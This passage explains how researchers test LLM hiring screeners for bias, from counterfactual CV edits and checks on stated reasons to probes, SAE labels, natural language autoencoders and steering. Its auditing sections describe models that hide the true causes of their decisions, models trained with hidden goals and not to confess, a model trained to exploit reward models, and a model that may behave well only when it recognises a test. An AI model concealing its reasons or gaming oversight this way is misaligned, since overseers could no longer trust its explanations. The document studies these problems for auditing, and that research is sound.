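An easy and obvious remedy for effects like these is to tell the model to ignore gender and race. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, compared models' decisions under that instruction with their decisions when the information was absent. They adapted an existing dataset into 65 yes-or-no scenarios about loans, promotions and similar decisions. Each scenario had eight versions, one for each combination of two genders and four races, plus a blind version that gave neither attribute and used "they" as the pronoun. They measured the score for "yes" minus the score for "no", the same kind of quantity as the screener's D.

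The table gives the average distance between a model's answer and its own blind answer, in units of D:

| What the model was told | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Not to discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| To ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| To answer as if it didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| To consider only a redacted copy, with the original still in the conversation | 3.81 | 7.25 |

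Every instruction moved the answers further from the blind ones, but the instructions mostly reduced the average gaps between groups, and with the redacted copy those gaps were no longer detectable. The two results are compatible. Suppose the blind CV gets D = −1, the woman's version −0.5 and the man's −1.5. An instruction that moves both versions to +2 closes the gap, but both applicants now get interviews that the blind screener would have refused. Someone who measured only the gap between groups would conclude that the instruction had worked.

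Christian and Mazor succeeded when they gave each model the answer from a separate copy of itself that had seen only the redacted scenario. Both models mostly followed that answer, the distance fell below its starting value, and no significant group gaps remained. Christian and Mazor did this redacting themselves. When they left the redacting to the models, GPT-4.1 consulted a copy in only 24% of cases after being told to ignore the attributes, and a third of those requests still contained gendered pronouns.

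So asking a model what it would have said without a piece of information is a poor substitute for running it without that information. Removing the information is harder with real CVs than with these templates. After the name and pronouns are deleted, a CV may still mention a women's football team or a career break, and a screener may infer gender from either.

### When the edit changes more than one thing

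A name can signal age and class as well as gender, and more extensive edits introduce more unintended differences. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, made male and female versions of 2,484 CVs and asked five models to estimate a salary. Every model gave the male versions higher estimates on average, by 1% to 3%. But the wording also differed, with the male versions using words such as "decisive" and the female versions words such as "empathetic".

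To separate the two influences, they took 300 CVs and crossed them. Each set of descriptive words appeared once with a man's name, title and pronouns and once with a woman's. In this design the two effects add up to the full gap. These are the results when the prompt cast the model as an ordinary recruiter, as percentages of the average estimate for the original female versions:

| Model | Name, title and pronouns | Descriptive words | Full gap |
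|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.41 (not significant) | +1.03 | +0.62 |
| DeepSeek | +1.47 | +1.03 | +2.50 |
| Llama | +1.33 | +2.34 | +3.67 |
| Mistral | +1.19 | +2.48 | +3.67 |

This experiment gives no sign that a gender feature lowers the salaries GPT-4o-mini recommends for women. A researcher searching the model's activations would do better to start with a feature for assertive language, though one who saw only the full gap might look for a gender feature.

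Carefully worded edits don't establish whether the effect will appear in real use. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, kept the candidates the same and changed the job adverts given to six small open models. Adverts full of words like "competitive" lowered the scores of female candidates, and adverts with words like "supportive" partly reversed this. Their main gender comparison is confounded because job titles changed along with the wording, from "Senior Sales Strategist" to "Patient Care Coordinator". Their race comparison held titles fixed, and phrases such as "seamless cultural fit" lowered the scores of non-White candidates. Adding realistic context can also make a remedy fail, as it did with simple anti-bias instructions in a hiring study by Karvonen and Marks.

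Even a clean edit, tested in realistic conditions, doesn't show how the model arrived at its recommendation internally, and a small effect may be the net result of two features whose effects partly cancel. The test does identify cases to investigate inside the model. In the GPT-3.5-turbo audit, a researcher with access to the model could start with the 1,396 pairs in which the name changed the decision.

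### Whether stated reasons reveal the attribute

Asking the model why it rejected Maria would be much easier than testing it, but its stated reasons may leave out gender. In the doctor study, Gillani and Baig asked for a reason with each choice, and gender and ethnicity each appeared in at most 0.03% of the reasons. A name that shifts choices by 2.5 points is decisive in only a small share of cases, so even accurate reasons would mention gender in perhaps a few per cent of cases. The observed rate is about a hundred times lower.

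A better test checks the model's stated reasons in the cases where the attribute changed the answer. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) automates this test for hiring, loans and university admissions. One language model proposes attributes that might matter and writes pairs of inputs that vary each one. Another discards pairs that seem to change anything else, which removed 42% of the proposed attributes. The system reports an attribute if it significantly shifts decisions but the written reasoning cites it as a factor in at most 30% of the pairs where the decisions differ.

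The system found such attributes in all seven models tested. In hiring, five models favoured women, usually without citing gender. In a loan example, Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one version of an application and approved another that differed only by a sentence about religion. It explained both decisions by the same debt-to-income ratio, which it treated as disqualifying in the first case and acceptable in the second.

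Arcuschin and colleagues tested the method by planting biases in a model through its instructions. The system caught 34 of the 40 biases the model was told to hide and correctly excluded all 40 the model was told to state. It is less reliable at identifying whether a model merely mentions a factor or gives it as a reason for its recommendation. Grok 4.1 Fast, for example, mentioned demographics far more often than the other models, sometimes only to call them irrelevant, and the system could count such a remark as disclosure.

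Planted cues give similar results outside hiring. In *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), four models answered multiple-choice questions after reading that an expert had picked a particular wrong option. The remark made the models 64 to 68 percentage points more likely to choose that option. When asked afterwards to explain their answers, three of the models attributed their answers to the remark in at most 1.8% of cases, and the fourth in 6.4%.

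Models could also credit information that made no difference. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) therefore scores omissions and false attributions together, so that a model that always credits a cue and one that never does both score 0.50. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) extends counterfactual checks of explanations to behaviour without planted cues.

However, a model's stated reason sometimes identifies something that would change its choice. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) had small open models choose between encyclopedia entries and say what a rejected entry lacked. He then added the missing fact to that entry and asked again. In one run with three models, this changed the choice more often than adding an irrelevant sentence did, with an odds ratio of 3.57 (95% interval 1.54 to 8.26). The effect was not significant with three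 other models, or when the original three had six options instead of four. The same test could be used on the screener. If it rejects Maria for lacking management experience, we could add some to her CV and measure whether D rises.

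## Reading internal states: what probes, feature labels and verbal descriptions show

A model's stated reasons often leave out what changed its answer, so researchers with access to the model also read its activations. They can fit a probe for a property they chose in advance, look up the labels of active SAE latents, or have another language model describe the activations in words. Any of these methods can correctly describe an internal state that the recommendation doesn't depend on.

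### Training and testing a probe

A probe for gender turns the residual stream h at one layer into a probability, using weights w and a number b:

```
P(woman) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))
```

Training adjusts w and b until P is high for women's CVs and low for men's. The weights come from the researcher's labels, so the screener itself may not compute the same sum anywhere.

A good fit to the training CVs is nearly worthless as evidence, because a linear probe on GPT-2 small's 768 numbers can almost always fit any labels for up to 769 CVs perfectly, even labels from coin tosses. The basic check is therefore to score the probe on held-out CVs, which were not used to fit it. Each applicant's CVs should all be on the same side of the split. If Maria applied for two jobs and one of her CVs is on each side, the probe can score well by recognising her.

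Control labels measure how much a probe can achieve by memorising. The researcher tosses a coin for each first name, gives every CV with that name the resulting label, trains the same kind of probe on these labels, and tests it on new CVs with the same names. Because the labels are random, any accuracy above 50% comes from memorised names. If the gender probe scores 94% and the control probe 90%, the gender result may also come mostly from memorised names. A control score of 55% would suggest that the gender probe has found something that women's CVs share.

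Neither check catches a confound in the dataset. Suppose the pool has equal numbers of women and men, and 90% of the women but 10% of the men have a career break. A probe that responds only to career breaks will then get 90% accuracy on gender, even on held-out CVs, because they come from the same pool. Its accuracy drops to 50% on a test set where half of the women and half of the men have breaks.

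A probe that passes every check shows that gender is readable at that layer. A probe of Screener A, which ignores gender, would pass too. This case is realistic because a model that learned to continue all kinds of text needs information about gender to choose between "he" and "she", and may compute it whether or not the current question requires it. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) distinguishes whether a claim is true of an activation from whether it describes the model's later computation. A failed probe is also inconclusive, since the model could store gender in a form that a weighted sum can't pick out.

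### Where a latent's label comes from

Labelling usually runs automatically. Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, describe the procedure that Transluce, an interpretability platform, uses for single neurons, and the same recipe works for SAE latents:

1. Collect the texts on which the neuron is most active.
2. Have a language model propose several descriptions of what those texts share.
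3. Give each description to another model, which has to predict from it how active the neuron will be on various texts.
4. Keep the description that gives the best predictions.

The third step makes the label testable, but the best of several descriptions can still be poor. A latent that is most active on CVs with women's names may also respond weakly to many other things, which the top examples won't show. A careful tester therefore samples CVs across the latent's whole range of activity and looks for CVs that fit the label but don't activate the latent. Summaries of labels need even more caution. Transluce groups neurons with similar descriptions and has a model write a title for each group, but the procedure doesn't test that title against the neurons' activity.

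Even a perfect label of this kind describes which inputs activate the latent. What later layers do with it is a separate fact.

Dasdan and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B 54 moral prompts, including versions of the trolley problem, in which someone must decide whether to sacrifice one person to save five. About 5% of the neurons listed by the platform they used had ethics-related descriptions. When neurons were ranked by activity, the highest of these was typically third in the trolley prompts and ninth in the others. The researchers claim only that this activity varies with the framing of the prompt, which is as far as their evidence goes, and leave its influence on the model's verdicts to intervention studies. They also point out that the small share of ethics labels doesn't show that ethics plays a small role, because features without such labels might carry out the moral reasoning.

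### Whether a feature comes back

The "female applicant" latent might exist only because of the SAE's random starting weights or the number of latents the researcher chose.

To test the first possibility, the researcher retrains the SAE on the same activations, starting from different random weights. For each latent in the first SAE, the researcher finds the latent in the second with the closest direction and checks whether both are active on the same CVs. If the "female applicant" latent has a close match in nine out of ten retrained SAEs, it is unlikely to be an accident of one training run.

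Changing the SAE's size tests the second possibility. Where a small SAE has one latent for career breaks, a larger one may have separate latents for parental leave, illness and redundancy. Lin and Liu cite a mismatch between SAEs of different sizes, which is an example of the same instability. This instability matters for causal tests because removing the small SAE's "career break" latent removes more than removing the large one's "parental leave" latent, so two researchers could report very different effects on D for the same screener.

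Recurrence is limited evidence that a latent represents a single concept, because the retrained SAEs share the same training activations and objective. If gender and career breaks are correlated in the data, a latent that mixes them can recur every time. A latent that doesn't recur may still be useful, since two SAEs can divide the same information differently. It makes sense to repeat the later edits with several SAEs and report how much the effect varies.

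### Turning an activation into words and back

Probes and SAEs restrict the researcher to chosen labels or a fixed list of latents. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) produces free text instead. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, the technical paper behind Anthropic's pre-release audits, build one from two copies of the model under study. The verbaliser takes an activation h and writes a description z. The reconstructor reads only z and produces an estimate ĥ of the activation. Training rewards descriptions that bring ĥ close to h, and the usual score is the fraction of variance explained:

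```
FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h_mean‖²)
```

A reconstructor that always guesses the average activation scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

A description can get a high score without being true or even readable. To make the descriptions readable, the researchers first trained both copies on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" while reading a passage. That step alone gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. They acknowledge that this training builds unknown biases into the descriptions.

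Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that accurate reconstruction shows only that a text contains enough information to identify an activation, and that such a text can still wrongly describe what the activation does. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) recounts an early result, from a similar method, that fits this objection. The descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but linear probes were better at classifying the same activations.

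The descriptions often contain false statements. When the input was about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about a text's theme were more reliable than specific details, and that statements that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more often true. Deleting a true statement also tended to harm the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but not consistently enough to show whether a particular statement was true. All these checks concern statements about the input, which a reader can compare with the original text, but a reader can't check a statement such as "the model suspects a test" that way.

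The verbaliser is also a capable language model, so it can draw conclusions that the original model never drew. If the activation preserves the phrase "captain of the women's football team", the verbaliser can write "female applicant" even if the screener never inferred that the applicant was a woman. Activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about an activation, have the same problem. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, warn that the oracles hallucinate and are hard to evaluate, because an oracle may recover the input text and answer from the text.

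Tools that read activations can also miss things. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes oracles trained on activations from models that used a secret word while avoiding saying it. These oracles developed blind spots for the secret concept. If a reading doesn't mention gender, the tool may have failed to detect it.

### CHIVE: do readings help to predict behaviour?

If a reading reveals why a model did something, it should help someone predict what the model would do under different conditions. *Would this change your answer?*, from Anthropic and its fellows programme in August 2026, tests this with a procedure called CHIVE, which finds odd behaviour that nobody planted and measures what changes it:

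1. **Sample.** The target model answers each prompt 30 times. Most of the prompts come from real conversations with chatbots.
2. **Screen.** Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses and flags unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of them. It also writes a yes-or-no question for detecting the behaviour.
3. **Investigate.** An agent tries 5 to 15 edits to the prompt. For each edit, it collects 30 new responses and measures how the rate of the behaviour changes.
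4. **Verify.** A separate judge scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B was explaining a short program that contained the function randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 responses, Gemma misstated the range of numbers the function returned. After the agent renamed the two parameters "a" and "b" without changing the arithmetic, the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 responses. Gemma had apparently relied on the parameter names.

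The researchers turned such experiments into claims that a given edit would change the rate of a behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. They kept a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and as false if it was at most 15. The false claims were plausible, because each came from an edit that the investigating agent had thought worth trying. After filtering out vague, confounded and unrepeatable cases, they had 1,294 claims about Gemma.

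A predictor then read the original transcript and gave the probability that each claim was true. Some predictors could also make up to five calls to a tool that read Gemma's activations. The oracle answered questions about a stretch of the transcript. The NLA gave a description at up to 32 positions per call, and the SAE gave the 15 most active latents, with their labels, at up to 32 positions. None of the predictors could edit the prompt or the activations, since that would have amounted to running the experiment. The table gives each predictor's AUROC:

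| Predictor | Transcript only | With oracle | With NLA | With SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved on the transcript alone, and two clearly lowered Gemini's score. The result was the same when the target was Qwen3-8B, a smaller open model from Alibaba. When Opus was allowed more or fewer tool calls, or more or fewer positions per call, its score differed from its transcript-only score by between −0.012 and +0.004, and none of these differences was significant.

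Each tool reversed Opus's answer on 8% to 16% of claims, but the gains and losses in accuracy cancelled out. With the NLA, accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on false claims and fell from 73% to 63% on true claims, because the descriptions made Opus more likely to answer that an edit would have no effect.

Two cases from earlier runs show how a reading could help or mislead. In the first, Gemma had wrongly explained a fragment of code as a trick to prevent compiler optimisation, and the transcript-only predictor guessed that the surrounding code had prompted this. The NLA's descriptions mentioned optimisation but nothing specific to the surrounding code, so the predictor given those descriptions correctly inferred that Gemma would repeat the mistake with the fragment alone. In the second, a user asked what goals streamers on the video site Twitch set, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc",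 which the user had not mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from a default setting for a different tool. The NLA's descriptions were about generating examples of famous streamers, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference.

The researchers' main explanation is that the tool outputs almost always describe both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never the causal relation between them. They found an explicit causal statement in the NLA output for only three of 479 true claims (0.6%). Weaker hints of causation appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but adding them to the transcript-only prediction raised AUROC by just 0.001. A description of the activations in either screener A or screener B could likewise mention a female applicant and a likely rejection.

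One possible reason is that activations don't contain the relation. They record what the model computed on this input, whereas its response to a different input also depends on the weights. A separate test is consistent with this. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) gave Qwen3-8B a series of 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square beside the correct answer, then one with the square beside a wrong answer. When Qwen got the last question wrong, a judge read an NLA description and decided whether the square had influenced the answer. The researchers checked the judge's decision by rerunning the question without the misleading square. Scores rose early in the NLA's training and then levelled off. Better versions of the NLA didn't raise them, although they did help on most other tests. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may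 carry little information about what the model would have done otherwise. Alternatively, the information may be there and current tools may fail to extract it.

### Why the CHIVE researchers still use the tools

CHIVE only covers questions that a prompt edit can answer, and anyone who can edit the prompt doesn't need a reading tool. *Would this change your answer?* therefore treats the test as a proxy for harder cases, such as those in Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. Behaviour in those cases tends to be more sophisticated than a coding slip, and may have clearer representations. The claims also tend to be about what the model believed, for example that it knew its code was concealing misconduct. Such a belief can matter even if nobody knows whether it caused anything, and the researchers argue that only reading tools provide evidence about such internal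 states.

In a comment below the forum version, *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, one of the researchers gives the example of a model that may refrain from serious harm only because it has recognised that it is in a test. The obvious way to check would be to make the scenario more realistic, but it is very hard to build a convincing scenario in which a model could kill someone. The researcher also says the CHIVE result lowered their view of the tools' usefulness and reliability, because the tools could plausibly have helped there and didn't.

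The researchers also acknowledge a weakness in appealing to a model's beliefs. The statement "The model viewed its permissions bypass as legitimate" is reassuring only if the model would have held back had it not viewed the bypass as legitimate, and that is a causal claim. They advise treating causal claims from these tools as only suggestive, and comparing each reading with what someone could have learned from the transcript.

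Another common defence is that readings are good for generating hypotheses, which other methods can then test. *Would this change your answer?* also tests this claim, using four behaviours that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had investigated with NLAs. Two older Claude models were given a description of each behaviour and asked for possible causes. The cause found with the NLA was among the first three guesses in at least 6 of 10 attempts for every behaviour and both models. However, the people who wrote the descriptions knew the answers and may have picked out the telling details, which an investigator would have to find in a long and confusing transcript.

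### Finding behaviour that researchers planted

These tools are well regarded because of their results in a different kind of test. Researchers train a model to have a hidden habit or goal, and an auditor who doesn't know what it is tries to find it.

The largest such test is *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave each version of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or subtly favouring Russia's interests. Some versions learned the behaviour from example conversations and others from invented documents describing it. The researchers then trained each version not to confess, using one of two methods, which produced 56 models. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses per investigation and succeeded if any was right.

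With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. With the best tool, which needed no access to the model's internals, it succeeded in 58.0%. This tool had a second model write many varied openings, which the target then continued as plain text. Tools that read or edit activations helped only with some kinds of training. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession. They made almost no difference when example conversations replaced the documents, and they lowered success by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points under the stronger training against confession.

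SAEs added little overall but made a large difference in one case. One model was sceptical of AI regulation. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs by chatting with the model and in 8 of 16 with an SAE, whose labels pointed it towards regulation. Two text-only tools found the same behaviour in 15 of 16 runs.

The auditing test by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave a better result for NLAs. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit known flaws in reward models, the systems that score answers during training. This training gave it dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, and the auditor had to find the motive behind them. Anthropic reports that auditors with an NLA succeeded 12% to 15% of the time without seeing the target's training data. Auditors without one succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. The NLA's own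 training data contained nothing about the planted motive, so the improvement can't have come from that data. However, an NLA trained on a later layer described individual habits but not the motive that connected them.

### Why the results disagree

Planting a behaviour may make it unusually easy to read. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Minder, Dumas and colleagues studied 33 models that had gone through extra training on a single narrow subject. They ran each model on 10,000 web texts before and after this training, and averaged the change in activations over the first five tokens. The average change revealed the subject even though the texts were unrelated to it. An agent that could see these results and ask five questions identified the broad subject for 91% of the models, compared with 39% for an agent that could ask 50 questions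 but could not see the results.

The trace mostly disappeared when Minder and colleagues mixed enough unrelated text into the extra training. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace. Real models acquire their habits from this kind of broad training, so success with planted habits may not carry over to them.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested whether this could simply reflect how strongly each model showed its habit. They used seven training methods to plant three harmless habits, such as bringing up submarines in military conversations, in small models, and adjusted the training so that versions with the same habit showed it about equally often. How easily the tools could find the habit still varied widely. The habit was often hardest to find when the researchers had worked it into the model's original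 training data, which is closer to how real habits arise.

This explains part of the disagreement. A secret word or hidden motive can show up in a reading even though it appears nowhere in the prompt, so an auditor can look for whatever seems out of place. In the CHIVE cases, the cause was usually an ordinary part of the prompt, like a parameter name. It didn't stand out in the readings, and the predictor could already see it in the transcript.

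The two kinds of test also differ in that an auditor looking for a planted habit wants to know what is in the model, while CHIVE is about what would happen if something changed. Bazzani and Mossing provide some evidence that this difference matters in its own right. With almost every phrasing of the question, Qwen3-8B was better at judging when a book was written, or an essay writer's native language, from NLA descriptions than from the text itself. Nobody had planted that information, so the tools can read some natural states, even though they did not help determine whether the misleading square had changed Qwen's answer. But Claude Opus 4.8 was far better than Qwen at judging these attributes from the text alone, so the descriptions may add little for a stronger model.

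None of these studies put a CHIVE-style question to a model with a planted behaviour. Doing so would help to separate the two explanations, both of which are reasons for caution with the screener. The screener's treatment of gender probably comes from broad training, the applicant's name is already visible on the CV, and the company wants to know whether changing the gender would change the advice. If a "female applicant" latent is active, the researcher can intervene on it.

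## Steering and removing features: does the recommendation move?

If a "female applicant" latent is active on Maria's CV, a researcher can steer or ablate it while the screener processes the CV and see whether D changes. Either edit takes only a line of arithmetic, but it is harder to tell what a change in D, or the lack of one, implies about how the screener treats an unedited CV.

### Three ways to edit a direction

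Each edit uses a direction u of length 1. A common way to find one is to average the activations over women's CVs, subtract the average over men's CVs, and divide the result by its length. The dot product h · u gives the position of a CV's activation vector h along u.

```
add the direction          h_new = h + α u
project it out             h_new = h − (h · u) u
shift it to the midpoint   h_new = h − (h · u − b) u
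```

The number α sets the strength and sign of the push, and b is halfway between the average positions of women's and men's CVs. The third edit is called affine concept editing.

Suppose the residual stream held only two numbers, with an average of (5, 5) on women's CVs and (2, 1) on men's. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so u = (0.6, 0.8). The average woman's position is 7, the average man's is 2, and b is 4.5. Maria's CV has h = (6, 3), which puts her at 6. If D falls by 0.4 for every unit along u, the edits have these effects:

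| Edit | Maria's new h | Her new position | Change in D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the direction, with α = −5 | (3, −1) | 1 | +2.0 |
| Project it out | (2.4, −1.8) | 0 | +2.4 |
| Shift it to the midpoint | (5.1, 1.8) | 4.5 | +0.6 |

Projecting out u sets an applicant's position to zero, which isn't a neutral value here. The average man is at 2, so this edit moves Maria further to the male side than a typical man. The drawback of adding the direction is that the same α moves Maria and Mark by the same distance, so in this simple case the gap between them doesn't change. The other two edits give both applicants the same position, which removes whatever part of the gap came from u.

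Researchers can edit an SAE latent in a similar way. In *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026), changing a latent from its current value f to a new value α amounts to adding (α − f) times the latent's direction to h. The part of h that the SAE failed to reconstruct stays unchanged. Setting α to zero removes the latent.

### Removing race and gender from hiring decisions

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) used the midpoint edit on a task very like the screener's. They made four versions of each of 111 real CVs from IT workers, with names and pronouns that signalled a Black man, a Black woman, a White man or a White woman. A model then answered "yes" or "no" to whether the candidate should be interviewed. Every prompt contained one of four anti-bias instructions, such as a reminder that discrimination is illegal.

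With a bare description of the task, the racial gap in interview rates averaged about 2 points or less in each of the four open models. Karvonen and Marks then added realistic details: the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. In some runs they also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Even with the anti-bias instructions still in place, gaps of up to 12 points appeared, always in favour of Black and female applicants. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also showed such gaps. Deleting the phrases about diversity from Meta's culture description made little difference to the gaps. When the models wrote out their reasoning before answering, race and gender never appeared in it.

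The edit, which needs access to the activations, was possible only on the open models:

1. **Collect activations.** Karvonen and Marks ran each model on synthetic decision scenarios, such as credit and hiring decisions, and averaged its activations for each racial group and each gender at every layer.
2. **Find the directions.** They subtracted one group's average from the other's, divided each number by its standard deviation, and scaled the result to length 1.
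3. **Find the midpoints.** They computed b for race and for gender at each layer.
4. **Edit.** While the model processed the real CVs, they shifted its activations to both midpoints at every token position in every layer.

The table averages results over the four anti-bias instructions when the prompt contained Meta's text. A positive gap means the model favoured Black applicants. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

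| Model | Racial gap before (points) | Racial gap after (points) | Interview rate before | Interview rate after | Change in MMLU (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 27B | 2.1 | −0.5 | 79.6% | 79.3% | −0.5 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 3.8 | 0.5 | 83.1% | 86.7% | −1.1 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 10.3 | 0.2 | 53.5% | 67.0% | −3.7 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 11.6 | −0.6 | 39.7% | 32.9% | −0.1 |

Across all the settings tested, the remaining gaps were typically under 1 point and always below 2.5. These figures are averages, though, so gaps in opposite directions cancel out. In Gemma-3 12B, the racial gap after the edit ranged from 1.8 points in favour of Black applicants under one instruction to 2.7 points in favour of White applicants under another. One instruction left the same model with a 5.4-point gap in favour of women. Each rate comes from only about 222 CVs, so some of this variation is due to chance.

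Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in interview rates mainly to correcting bias. That explanation fits Mistral, where the rate for Black applicants fell from 45.5% to 32.7% while the rate for White applicants stayed near 33%. In Gemma-3 12B, however, both groups' rates rose to about 67%, well above the favoured group's original 58.6%. Closing a gap doesn't require raising the rate of the group that is already ahead, so the edit probably changed something besides bias.

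In preliminary trials, projecting the directions out worked for Gemma-2 and Mistral but left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. Karvonen and Marks suggest that Gemma-3 is more sensitive because its activations are very large. If activations normally lie far from zero along a direction, projecting it out changes them greatly.

### How far the hiring result supports the four claims

The experiment supports the use claim most strongly. With the instructions and CVs unchanged, the edit nearly eliminated the gaps, which is good evidence that the models' unequal treatment depended on information along the edited directions. The experiment doesn't show which layers or positions mattered, because the edit covered all of them. The edit also changed race and gender together, so the experiment can't establish that the race direction alone closed the racial gap.

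In a separate test relevant to the label claim, Karvonen and Marks removed the names from the CVs and added membership of a college alumni network. Gemma-3 12B favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, over those from Georgetown and Emory by 7.6 points on average. After the edit to the model, it favoured the Georgetown and Emory candidates by about 2 points. The directions came from a dataset unrelated to these colleges, so they probably capture more than particular names. Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that the colleges may also differ in prestige and other respects.

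Moving from synthetic scenarios to real CVs was a demanding test. An earlier attempt to erase racial information from two smaller models had only about halved their bias and transferred poorly between prompt templates. But the real CVs all came from IT workers, and the prompts had no detailed job descriptions. The claimed benefit is untested because nobody measured whether the edited models chose people who did the job better.

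Karvonen and Marks report no control with random directions. Such a control matters because general damage to a model can also close a gap, for example if the model starts to accept almost everyone. This explanation is unlikely for Gemma-2 and Mistral, because their MMLU scores hardly changed and their interview rates stayed well away from 0% and 100%. It is harder to rule out for Gemma-3 12B, where testing a random direction would be an easy check.

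### Checking that an edit is specific

The researcher picks a random direction and moves the activations along it by the same distance as in the real edit. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction will almost certainly be nearly perpendicular to the gender direction. If D changes as much as it did in the real edit, the original effect had little to do with gender.

*How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) included such a control. It studied biases in which a cue in the prompt, such as the user's opinion, pulled the model towards a wrong answer. Subtracting a direction for these biases lowered the rate of biased answers by up to 42 percentage points, and adding it raised the rate by up to 7 points. On the same questions without the cue, models still answered 94% to 98% correctly. An equally strong edit along a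 random direction left accuracy at 99%, so the bias edit itself slightly reduced accuracy.

A random direction can be too weak a placebo, because activations may hardly vary along it on ordinary text, in which case training may not have made later layers sensitive to it. A stricter placebo is a direction computed in the same way as the one being tested, but from a difference that shouldn't affect the recommendation. In a study of mortgage decisions, *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026) used the difference between sets of names from the same racial group.

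The researcher should also try several strengths, preferably multiples of the natural gap. In the two-number example, the average woman and man are 5 units apart, so α = −5 is one natural gap and α = −50 is ten. An effect that grows gradually with strength and reverses when α changes sign is more convincing than one that appears at a single setting. If the researcher picks the strength with the best result, they should measure the reported effect on CVs that weren't used to pick it.

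### Side effects and plain prompts

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (October 2024) was an early systematic test of steering strengths and side effects. Anthropic steered Claude 3 Sonnet with 29 SAE features related to social bias and politics, at strengths from −20 to 20. Scores on general knowledge held up fairly well between −5 and 5 but dropped sharply outside that range, where the model sometimes became unusable.

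Even within the safe range, the features' labels were poor guides to their effects. Raising a feature labelled "gender bias awareness" from −5 to 5 increased the model's gender bias score by 10% and its age bias score by 13%. A feature for opposition to abortion increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while one about immigration changed them by 3.9%. However, two features, labelled neutrality and multiple perspectives, lowered bias scores on all nine social dimensions tested. In a limited experiment, Anthropic found that ordinary prompts had comparable effects, both on the intended topic and on other topics.

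Larger comparisons with prompting soon made steering look worse. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) found that internal edits often made a model's text less coherent and did worse than prompts. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested a dozen methods on 500 concepts at each of four sites (two layers in each of two Gemma-2 models). Each method had to make the model work a concept into its answer to an unrelated instruction. A language model scored each answer from 0 to 2 for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The steering score was the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any of them made it zero. The benchmark also measured how well each method detected the concept in text.

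| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a light form of extra training | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference between group averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent, chosen by its existing label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent, chosen by how well it detects the concept | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Prompting was much better at steering than the other methods. The probe was among the best methods for detection and the worst for steering, and choosing SAE latents for detection accuracy didn't improve their steering. A researcher who trains a good gender probe and then pushes the screener along the probe's weights may therefore see little change in D even if the screener uses gender. Wu and colleagues also found that stronger steering made every method worse at following the instruction.

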